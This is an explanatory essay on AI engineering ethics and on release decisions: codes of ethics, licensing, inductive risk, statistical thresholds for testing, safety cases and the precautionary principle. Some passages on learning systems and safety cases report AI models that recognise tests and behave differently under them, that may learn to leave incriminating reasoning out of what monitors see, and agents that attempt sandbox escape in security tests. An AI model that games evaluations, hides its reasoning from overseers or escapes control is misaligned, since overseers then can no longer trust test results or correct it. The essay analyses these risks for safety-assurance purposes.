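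Everyone then read 11 short stories and, for each, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers based many of the stories on questions programmers posted in an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data, code quality and honesty towards customers. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test.

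The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any of the 11 stories, among either students or professionals. The counts for the Volkswagen story imply that 42 of the 105 professionals would have written the cheating software, including 21 who had just seen the code of ethics.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, though. In the story about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first action, against 59 per cent of those who didn't. With groups of 49 and 56 people, the code's true effect could plausibly be anything from a decrease of about 6 points to an increase of about 31. In some other stories, nearly everyone agreed whether or not they had seen the code, so it could have changed few answers.

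The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to behave ethically. McNamara and colleagues point out that they recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a deadline and a manager. None of the themes they took from the forum was about releasing a system with unpredictable risks, so the result bears only indirectly on Principle 2.5.

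McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in other fields that found fewer unethical choices where there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the result of McNamara and colleagues' own experiment to question how much guidelines achieve, but does not repeat the experiment. Repeating it with more people and with stories about AI would be worthwhile.

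Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal when asked whether they recognised any of the stories from the news, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to write it. This suggests a different approach, because developers may remember disasters better than numbered principles. However, students who follow the news may simply be more careful people.

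### Should AI engineers need a licence?

Licensing would give AI research control of entry and real discipline, the marks of a profession that it lacks. It might also help engineers resist pressure. If the law required a licensed engineer's signature before release, a manager could not simply overrule an engineer who refused, and a colleague asked to sign instead would also risk losing their licence.

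Signatures could also reduce the problem of many hands. Under the NSPE code, one engineer may take responsibility for a whole project only if qualified engineers sign the technical parts they prepared. A similar rule for the chest scans might have required someone to sign a statement that the training data matched the hospital's patients, and that person would have had a strong reason to ask about the portable scanner.

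It is less clear what an AI engineer could honestly sign. An engineer can certify that a bridge will carry forty tonnes, but no one could certify in the same way that a general-purpose model will behave safely. The AI engineer could certify that her team had run certain tests and obtained certain results. A licensing examination would have a similar limit, since it can test only what examiners already know about failure. There is also a danger that large companies would welcome a licence because it kept smaller rivals out.

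The United States has tried licensing software engineers. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which sets the country's engineering licence examinations, introduced one for software in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in the first five sittings, and the council ended it in 2019. Few software jobs required a licence, and many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. Opponents of licensing can fairly cite the low turnout as evidence that few developers will seek an optional licence, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a compulsory one.

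Many statements of AI ethics borrow their principles from medicine. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that medicine's principles work because of four things that AI development lacks. First, doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas developers also serve employers and shareholders whose interests may conflict with the users'. Second, medicine has a long history of working out what good practice is. Third, it has proven methods for turning principles into everyday decisions, such as ethics committees and consent procedures. Fourth, doctors who fall short can be sued or lose the right to practise.

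A licence would directly supply only the last of these four. It could require a developer to put the public first, but she would still depend on a company that earns money by releasing products. But medicine did not begin with all four either, and its licences and shared norms probably strengthened each other over time. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He also wanted more attention to the ethics of organisations, since a company's leaders usually decide what its engineers build.

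An oath would be easier to introduce than a licence. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni drafted one for people who work on AI, modelled on the Hippocratic oath. But it came with no body to hear complaints, and the experiment with the ACM code gives little reason to expect an oath alone to change much.

Established professions are meanwhile adapting their own rules. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, citing the rise of AI as one reason (ICE, 2026). Such a code can set out how civil engineers should use AI tools responsibly, but it binds the people who built the tools only if they are also members. To license those builders, a regulator would first have to decide what they must be able to show about a system before they sign off on it.

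## How much evidence of safety is enough before release

No amount of testing can prove that a system will never do harm, so whoever approves it has to decide when the evidence is good enough. That decision depends partly on statistics and partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a claim on incomplete evidence. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make ethical judgments as part of their work because of this risk. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. An inspector should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles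 has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question in that form.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will give one of them the wrong answer. It should instead tell both of them how probable it is that the batch is free of live virus, and let each weigh the consequences.

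Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has still accepted the claim that the probability is 99 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept claims of that kind either. But he considered the objection one of the most serious against his own view, which assumed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), argued that values have a role in scientific reasoning. People treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so a scientist who ignores the predictable results of an error is claiming an exemption from ordinary moral responsibility. Douglas also argued that scientists risk error long before they have a probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published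 in 1978. Pathologists have examined the study's rat liver slides at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists working at the request of the paper industry had to settle their disagreements by majority vote.

Any probability calculated from slides of the rats' livers depends on how pathologists classified the doubtful spots. Calling them all harmless makes dioxin look safer than it may be, and calling them all cancers makes it look more dangerous. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally spread such errors evenly, but at the higher doses the pathologists could recognise the poisoned livers under the microscope. The state of Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

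People who test AI systems face similar choices. Suppose a tester reads 3,000 records of an agent's work and finds five in which it opened a file it may not have had permission to open. The agent has a clean record if she decides these were harmless, but a failure rate of one in 600 tasks if she decides they were violations. A manager who sees only the final figure will not know that it depended on the tester's judgment.

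In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. If a committee wants risks rated "low", "medium" or "high", for instance, its adviser has to decide how to rate a borderline case.

Jeffrey's division of labour may still be useful inside a company, since the people who estimate a risk should probably not be the ones who profit from ignoring it, but somebody else still has to make the decision. Jeffrey pointed out that a gambler can bet less when he is less confident, whereas a skater who trusts the ice cannot arrange to fall only partway in. Similarly, a company that is 97 per cent sure its model is safe cannot release 97 per cent of it. It can reduce the risk by offering the model to fewer people, but it still has to decide whether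 those people get it.

### The release threshold

The method Jeffrey used for the skater also applies to the company's decision. Let B be the benefit of releasing the system if it is safe, and H the harm of releasing it if it is not. Both are relative to what would happen if the company withheld the system, so withholding it has a value of zero.

| | System is safe | System is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
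| **Release** | +B | −H |
| **Withhold** | 0 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pH. This is greater than zero when B is greater than p(B + H), so release is worthwhile only if:

p < B / (B + H)

In Jeffrey's example, a skater should go out on the ice if the probability p that it will break is below a threshold. An afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, so the threshold is one half. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so p is one fifth and he should skate. If the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 999, the threshold drops to one in 1,000. A company that was 99 per cent sure such a system was safe should not release it, because the expected result would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 999, or −9.

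The threshold depends heavily on whose losses H includes. If the company received the whole benefit but bore only 9 of the 999 units of harm, and considered only its own gains and losses, its threshold would be one in ten, a hundred times laxer than if it considered everyone's. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting and testing further, which is often best when the tests could change the decision and delay would do little harm.

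A more basic difficulty is that the company needs a value for p. Jeffrey noted that many statisticians of his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning one. Such grounds will often be lacking for a new kind of learning system, and the precautionary principle is one proposal for what to do then.

### What a clean test record can show

Testing is the obvious way to get better grounds. Suppose testers run a system n times and it never fails. Let q be its true failure rate, the chance that it fails in any one use. If each run has the same chance of failing and no run affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, so statisticians usually rule out any rate at which it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left is the one for which:

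(1 − q)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so q is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, the test results are compatible with about 1,000 failures a day. The system may fail far less often, or never, but 3,000 trials cannot show that. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

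Researchers studying dioxin gave each dose to 50 female rats. Douglas points out that a dose causing cancer in one extra rat in a hundred would have escaped notice in a group that small. A dose that looks safe may therefore have effects too rare for the study to detect. Larger studies would help, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

The failure rate q is how often the system goes wrong, while the probability p in the release threshold is how likely it is that the system is too dangerous to release. A 95 per cent bound on q therefore does not mean that p is 5 per cent. To estimate p from the test results, the company also needs a judgement, made before the tests, about how safe the system is likely to be.

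Suppose a company considers a failure rate of one in 1,000 unsafe, and initially thinks its system is equally likely to fail at exactly that rate or never to fail. An unsafe system would pass 3,000 trials without a failure about 5 per cent of the time, and a safe one would always pass. After 3,000 clean trials, the probability p that the system is unsafe is therefore 0.05/(0.05 + 1), or a little under 5 per cent. If p must be below one in 1,000 before release, this is nearly fifty times too high, and the company would need about 6,900 clean trials. It would need more if it had initially thought the system more likely to be unsafe.

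*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The company would presumably change the software many times in those years, and it is not clear how many of the earlier miles would still count. The most serious harms are often the hardest to test for because they are rare. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to make the same comparison for injuries.

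Society should not always wait for proof of safety. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that allowing driverless cars on the road once they were slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. But somebody still has to show that the cars are slightly safer, which takes billions of miles of driving.

Regulators have set a still higher standard for software that flies an airliner, wanting it to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that nobody can demonstrate this by testing. Someone who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without failing can expect only about an even chance that it will run for another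 year without failing. Knowing that the programmers worked carefully, or that mathematicians have proved parts of the program correct, adds some confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could add enough to meet the standard.

### Parnas and the missile shield

An engineer who concludes that nobody can test a system adequately may refuse to help build it, as David Parnas did in 1985. The US government had invited Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military work, to join a panel on the computing needed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day, but he resigned within weeks and explained his reasons in a set of short essays.

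Parnas argued that large programs become trustworthy as people use them and repair the faults they find. The missile shield's software would have to work the first time it was needed. Its makers could not stage a nuclear war to test it or know how the enemy would disguise its missiles, and an attack would be over before anyone could correct a fault. He therefore thought the United States could never trust the shield, even if it worked. The country would have to keep its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more because it could not assume that the shield would fail.

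The members who stayed reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible, though they agreed that the centralised designs then being discussed would be very hard to build and test. They recommended many battle stations that worked largely on their own, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform. The proposal had merit because a small station is much easier to test than a continental network. But the inference is sound only if the stations fail independently, and if they all ran the same program, one undiscovered fault could disable them all.

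Other supporters said a shield need not be perfect, since stopping most missiles would still save lives and discourage an attack. This argument lowers the standard the software has to meet, but without realistic tests nobody could say whether the shield would stop most missiles or hardly any. Parnas later wrote that scientists he consulted did not dispute his technical conclusions but told him the programme should go on because its money would advance computer science.

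The United States never built the shield, so events did not settle the argument. Parnas's reasoning seems sound for a system whose only realistic test is a catastrophe. It applies less well to most uses of AI, because a company can try a diagnostic program or a chatbot on a small scale and correct it, but better to the rare and severe failures of these systems, which a small trial is unlikely to reveal.

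### Why the arithmetic fails for learning systems

The rule of three gives discouraging results even though it assumes nearly ideal tests, in which trials resemble real use and don't affect one another. Learning systems tend to violate both conditions.

People find new uses for a general-purpose model after its release, and testers can sample only the uses they know about. Suppose one request in a hundred is of a kind missing from the tests, and the model fails at a tenth of those. It will fail once in every 1,000 requests overall, and testers could run a billion trials of the familiar kinds without finding out. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, according to the company's report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When staff began using a model designed to work on its own for long periods, it failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured.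 OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access.

Some users also look for failures on purpose. An attacker may need only an afternoon to find a fault that affects one ordinary request in a million, and can then publish the wording for others to copy. The average failure rate is a poor guide to this danger, because the danger depends on how hard people try to cause failures. The trials are also not always independent. Once OpenAI's agents began sharing messages in July, one agent's discovery changed what the others did.

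If a model can recognise tests, it may behave differently during them, and more tests of the same kind may not reveal the difference. Volkswagen's cheating diesel cars lowered their emissions when they detected a laboratory test, so more laboratory tests would only have confirmed the false result. A language model can learn to detect tests without being programmed to, because its training data include descriptions of AI tests and training may reward behaviour that satisfies a scorer. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the researchers' human baseline. Models have become considerably more capable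 since then.

Recognising a test does not by itself make a model behave differently. But suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and is always careful in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials would then be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The testers would not know which 300 to count. The error can also go in the opposite direction, as it apparently did in OpenAI's July security test.

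According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends that developers measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and halt further work if the result reaches a preset level. It also recommends hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that score the model, so that training does not teach it to leave out incriminating thoughts. These steps should help, but a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it.

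Tests are still useful because failing one is strong evidence of danger, even when passing it would be only weak evidence of safety. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did badly in internal tests. But developers who want to claim that a system is safe also need other evidence and a way to combine it all.

### How developers build a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the practice comes from safety-critical industries. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas the night before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable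 risk, so some risk may remain.

The writer starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For the hypothetical program that sorted chest scans, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to set the order in which this hospital's doctors read scans overnight. That would require at least the following:

- The program finds urgent cases at least as often as the night staff do. The evidence is the test on scans held back from training.
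- The test scans resemble the scans this hospital takes. The evidence would be a comparison of its scanners and patients with those in the test.
- If the program puts an urgent case at the bottom of the list, somebody notices in time. The evidence would be a trial with the staff who work at night.

Writing the case would have exposed the lack of evidence for the second claim before the portable scanner did. It would also have shown the manager that ending the staff's quick look through the scans removed the support for the last claim.

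For more powerful systems, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for safety into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. As systems improve, developers will find it harder to argue that their systems cannot cause serious harm. The argument from trustworthiness is especially weak if a model can recognise tests, because much of the evidence for trustworthiness is good behaviour in tests.

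A developer can argue that a model is safe to release because its control measures would hold even if the model misbehaved. Testers can check this by attacking those measures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes having teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes, and says that it relies on several layers of protection in case one fails. Three layers that each miss one attack in 100 will together miss one in a million if they fail independently, but one in 100 if a shared flaw makes them all miss the same attacks. Several of OpenAI's safeguards failed together in July, which is a reason to doubt calculations that assume independence.

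OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases on 28 September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards. This would require evidence earlier than release, which makes sense after an incident that began in a test. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

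### How a safety case can mislead

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, and may look mainly for evidence that it should. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recent safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that work on the safety case had suffered from a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. The people responsible treated the case as paperwork and missed the danger that probably caused the fire.

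Under OpenAI's guidelines, a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a dissenting report, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. A dissenting report would probably have helped with the Nimrod, whose dangers a sceptical engineer could have found. It helps less with a failure that nobody on either team has imagined. A safety case can cover only the hazards its writers list, and a neat diagram with evidence under every claim may make that list look complete.

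A long argument can also seem stronger than it is. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They found this difficult, although the attempt could improve the case by making its writers examine the weak points. Without a believable number, nobody can check a safety case against a threshold such as one in 1,000. Reviewers have to judge whether the argument is good enough, the judgment that Rudner said nobody could avoid.

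Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, think researchers need to rethink the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI. The makers of a new model know of far fewer past failures than engineers in older industries do, and the model's abilities may change during the training run that the case is supposed to justify. OpenAI's guidelines partly allow for this, since a new problem that could invalidate a case is supposed to trigger a plan for pausing all affected runs.

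The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, was unsure in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI fully carried them out. Outsiders will find that hard to judge unless they can see the cases. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the cases, but everyone with a veto works for the company, which gains from going ahead. OpenAI later proposed that developers across the industry should have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability, but it left open who would enforce this.

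## What the precautionary principle asks of those who build

Governments have often left dangerous products alone because nobody had proved them harmful. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, for instance, it was often too late to prevent severe damage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The precautionary principle is a family of rules meant to prevent such delays. Under all of them, lack of proof of harm is no reason to put off protective action, but they differ widely in how much they require of the people who build things.

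### The Rio and Wingspread versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them.

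In January 1998, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It places the "burden of proof" on whoever proposes the activity, not on the public.

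The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts (Turner and Hartzell 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*). A damage condition describes the harm, a knowledge condition sets how strong the evidence of that harm must be, and a remedy describes what to do when both conditions are met. Changing any of the three makes a version weaker or stronger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces the strong versions back to the United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 (Sunstein 2002, *The Paralyzing Principle*).

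| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | World Charter for Nature (1982) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage condition** | Serious or irreversible damage | Any harm to health or the environment | Potential adverse effects |
| **Knowledge condition** | Full certainty not needed | Cause and effect need not be fully established | Effects not fully understood |
| **Remedy** | Cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures of some kind | Do not proceed |
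| **Who must prove the case** | Not stated | The proponent | In effect, the proponent |

The Rio Declaration requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company could comply without taking any precautions, as long as it did not give scientific uncertainty as its reason. It could say, for example, that precautions would make it lose customers to a rival. The Wingspread Statement requires that somebody act, but it is written in the passive voice and does not identify who has to act or who pays. It therefore does not solve the problem of many hands for learning systems.

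Turner and Hartzell also distinguish four kinds of "precautionary measure". A company worried about agents escaping from a security test could choose not to run the test. It could make an escape less likely by cutting the internet connection, or limit the damage by running ten agents instead of a thousand. It could also arrange in advance to repair any damage and compensate the victims. Some of these measures would burden the company far more than others, yet any of them might satisfy the Wingspread statement.

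Shifting the burden of proof means that builders must show that a technology is safe to some agreed standard, whereas previously its opponents had to show that it was dangerous. A safety case is one way of doing this. Critics sometimes object that no builder could meet this burden, because nobody can prove that a technology is completely safe, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misunderstands the requirement. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that if the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to look for dangers. She suggests dividing the burden, so that opponents must offer some evidence of a serious threat and builders must then supply information about their product.

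### One release decision under three rules

Suppose a company can release a new system now or wait. Releasing it yields +10 if the system is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. Waiting yields +4 either way, because people keep using an older product.

| | System is harmless | System is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | +10 | −1,000 |
| **Wait** | +4 | +4 |

Several philosophers have interpreted the precautionary principle as maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing is −1,000 and the worst outcome of waiting is +4, so under maximin the company should wait. The company can apply the rule without knowing how likely the harm is, which makes the rule attractive when nobody can estimate that probability. But the company would have to wait even if it knew that the chance of harm was one in a billion.

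Expected value takes the probability into account. If p is the probability that the system is harmful, releasing is worth 10(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 10 − 1,010p. This is more than 4 only if:

p < 6/1,010

Compared with waiting, the company stands to gain 6 or lose 1,004 by releasing the system, so it should release it if the probability of harm is below about 0.6 per cent, the threshold from the previous section. But if the evidence is consistent with any probability between 0.01 and 5 per cent, the company cannot tell from this calculation whether to release the system.

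The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a third approach, based on what he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency requires that a version of the principle not recommend against its own remedy, as it would if the remedy were as dangerous as the harm. Efficiency requires choosing, from the remedies that pass this test, the one that sacrifices the least. For example, one version forbids any action for which there is credible evidence of a possible loss of 1,000. If there is such evidence against the system, the company may not release it. Waiting carries no such danger, so it is consistent. It is also efficient unless another remedy sacrifices less, such as a limited release worth +7 that removes the danger.

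The three approaches differ even more when waiting is also dangerous. Suppose the new system would help health agencies detect epidemics early. If the company waits, an epidemic that the system would have caught may spread.

| | Things go well | Things go badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Release now** | +10 | −1,000 (the system does harm) |
| **Wait** | +4 | −1,000 (the epidemic spreads) |

Maximin now favors neither option, since their worst outcomes are equal. If the loss from the epidemic were 1,001 instead, maximin would require the company to release the system, even if the system was almost certain to do harm and an epidemic was extremely unlikely.

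The company can still decide by expected value, but it needs a second probability, r, the chance of such an epidemic. Waiting is then worth 4 − 1,004r, and the company should release the system if p is less than (6 + 1,004r)/1,010. If r is 1 per cent, the threshold rises from about 0.6 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Under Steel's approach, the company first has to discard any version of the principle that a merely conceivable catastrophe can trigger, because that version would forbid both options. It should then look for the least demanding standard of evidence that avoids this contradiction. If testers have seen the system begin to do serious harm, while the epidemic is only speculation, a version that requires test evidence supports waiting. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, the company has to look for another remedy, such as giving the system only to health agencies,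 under supervision. That could provide most of the protection against epidemics with much less danger of harm.

All three approaches assume that somebody has thought of the bad outcome. An assessor of CFCs in 1950 would have had no reason to write −1,000 in any cell. The precautionary principle deals with uncertainty much better than with ignorance. However, a precaution against a known danger sometimes also protects against an unknown one, as cutting the internet connection would have done in July 2026.

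### Sunstein's charge of paralysis

Sunstein considers weak versions of the precautionary principle sensible, including the one in the Rio Declaration. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each one carries risks.

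One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might have allowed more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But the expense could also lead to deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. On the lowest estimate Sunstein cites, one person dies for every $7 million that regulation costs, so the stricter limit might cause nearly 30 deaths a year. Higher costs could also drive people to private wells containing even more arsenic. Sunstein does not endorse these figures, but if they are even possibly right, a regulator who had to avoid every plausible risk of death could neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone.

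He thinks people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. They also dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the people a new drug might injure seem to matter more than the people who will die waiting for it.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, presents this kind of criticism as a dilemma. On this view, weak versions of the principle are true but trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions contradict themselves. The charge of triviality seems too quick, because people did use the lack of proof as a reason not to restrict asbestos. The charge of contradiction is harder to answer, and Steel finds several of the usual replies inadequate.

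One of these is to ignore any danger for which the evidence falls below a fixed minimum. This rules out fanciful dangers, but the contradiction returns whenever the evidence for the remedy's dangers also meets that minimum. In the epidemic example, the company would still be forbidden both to release the system and to wait.

Another reply is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel answers that governments act when they regulate, so the harm a regulation causes also counts as harm done. His answer works for regulators but less well for builders, because a company that releases a dangerous system harms people, whereas a company that holds back a new one usually only fails to help them. This gives builders a reason for caution that regulators may lack, though it would not apply to switching off a system that hospitals already depend on.

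Stephen Gardiner's reply, published in 2006, was to limit maximin to cases where it makes sense. Drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, he proposed four conditions:

- People have no reliable way to work out how likely the outcomes are.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome.
- The outcomes are realistic, so that merely imaginary dangers do not count.

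Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The first version of the release decision could also meet his conditions. If the company cannot estimate p and cares little about the extra 6, it should wait. In the second version, waiting no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so his rule does not apply and the company does not face a contradiction.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy, since many other rules would also favour a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe. Sunstein has complained that real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. This is a fair criticism of Gardiner's rule as a general guide, but companies do not always take even cheap precautions. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its agents' reasoning in July 2026, but was not running it on the tests that went wrong.

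Steel's own reply is proportionality, which rules out any version of the principle that recommends against its own remedy. People have to adjust the harm or evidence the principle requires, or the remedy it recommends, until the contradiction disappears. This answers Sunstein's logical point but leaves much to judgment. Two engineers could choose different standards of evidence, both free of contradiction, and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

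Two cautious decision rules can lead to opposite choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a dose of iron acetate might save, though it would harm the animals that drink from it. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. Under maximin, people choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. They should therefore leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is −12 if they leave it and −17 if they treat it. Under minimax regret, people choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Treating the lake falls short by 5 if it would have recovered anyway or dies regardless, while leaving it alone falls short by 7 if the treatment would have saved it, so people should treat it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, but others prefer minimax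 regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

### Peterson's proof and Boyer-Kassem's reply

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued more formally that the precautionary principle is incoherent. He argued that the principle, used as a rule for choosing between actions, conflicts with other reasonable requirements on decisions. Under his version of the principle, if two actions could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the action less likely to do so.

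The precautionary principle conflicts mainly with what Peterson called the Archimedean condition. Roughly, this condition requires that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly balance a given loss of ordinary benefit. Suppose one plan for releasing a system is very useful and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a second plan is less useful but slightly safer. Under the condition, the company should have no preference between the plans if the second plan's chance of catastrophe is a certain amount below 2 per cent. But under Peterson's version of the principle, the company must always prefer the safer plan, however small the difference in risk.

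Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty was not general enough, that his Archimedean condition was doubtful, and that he had not formulated the principle properly. The second objection is that a catastrophe and an ordinary benefit may be incommensurable, meaning that no amount of one exactly makes up for the other. If so, there may be no point at which the two plans balance.

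This removes the contradiction from the principle, but a company that refused every such exchange would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. Most people do not live this way. The third objection seems more useful to a builder, because many versions of the principle do allow trade-offs. Rio, for instance, requires only cost-effective measures. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that the risk researcher Terje Aven's formulation has no such limit. Peterson's proof is a much more serious problem for versions like Aven's.

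### The cost of delay

Other critics accept that a precautionary rule can be coherent but think it does too much damage. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission first. He thought anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a compelling case that the result will be seriously harmful. He also argued that society can deal with most problems as they arise, and that if it makes policy by imagining the worst, it will miss the best outcomes.

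Medicines provide some of the clearest evidence for this view. Sunstein notes that when a government demands extensive testing, it protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, while people whom a delayed drug would have saved often never find out that it could have helped them.

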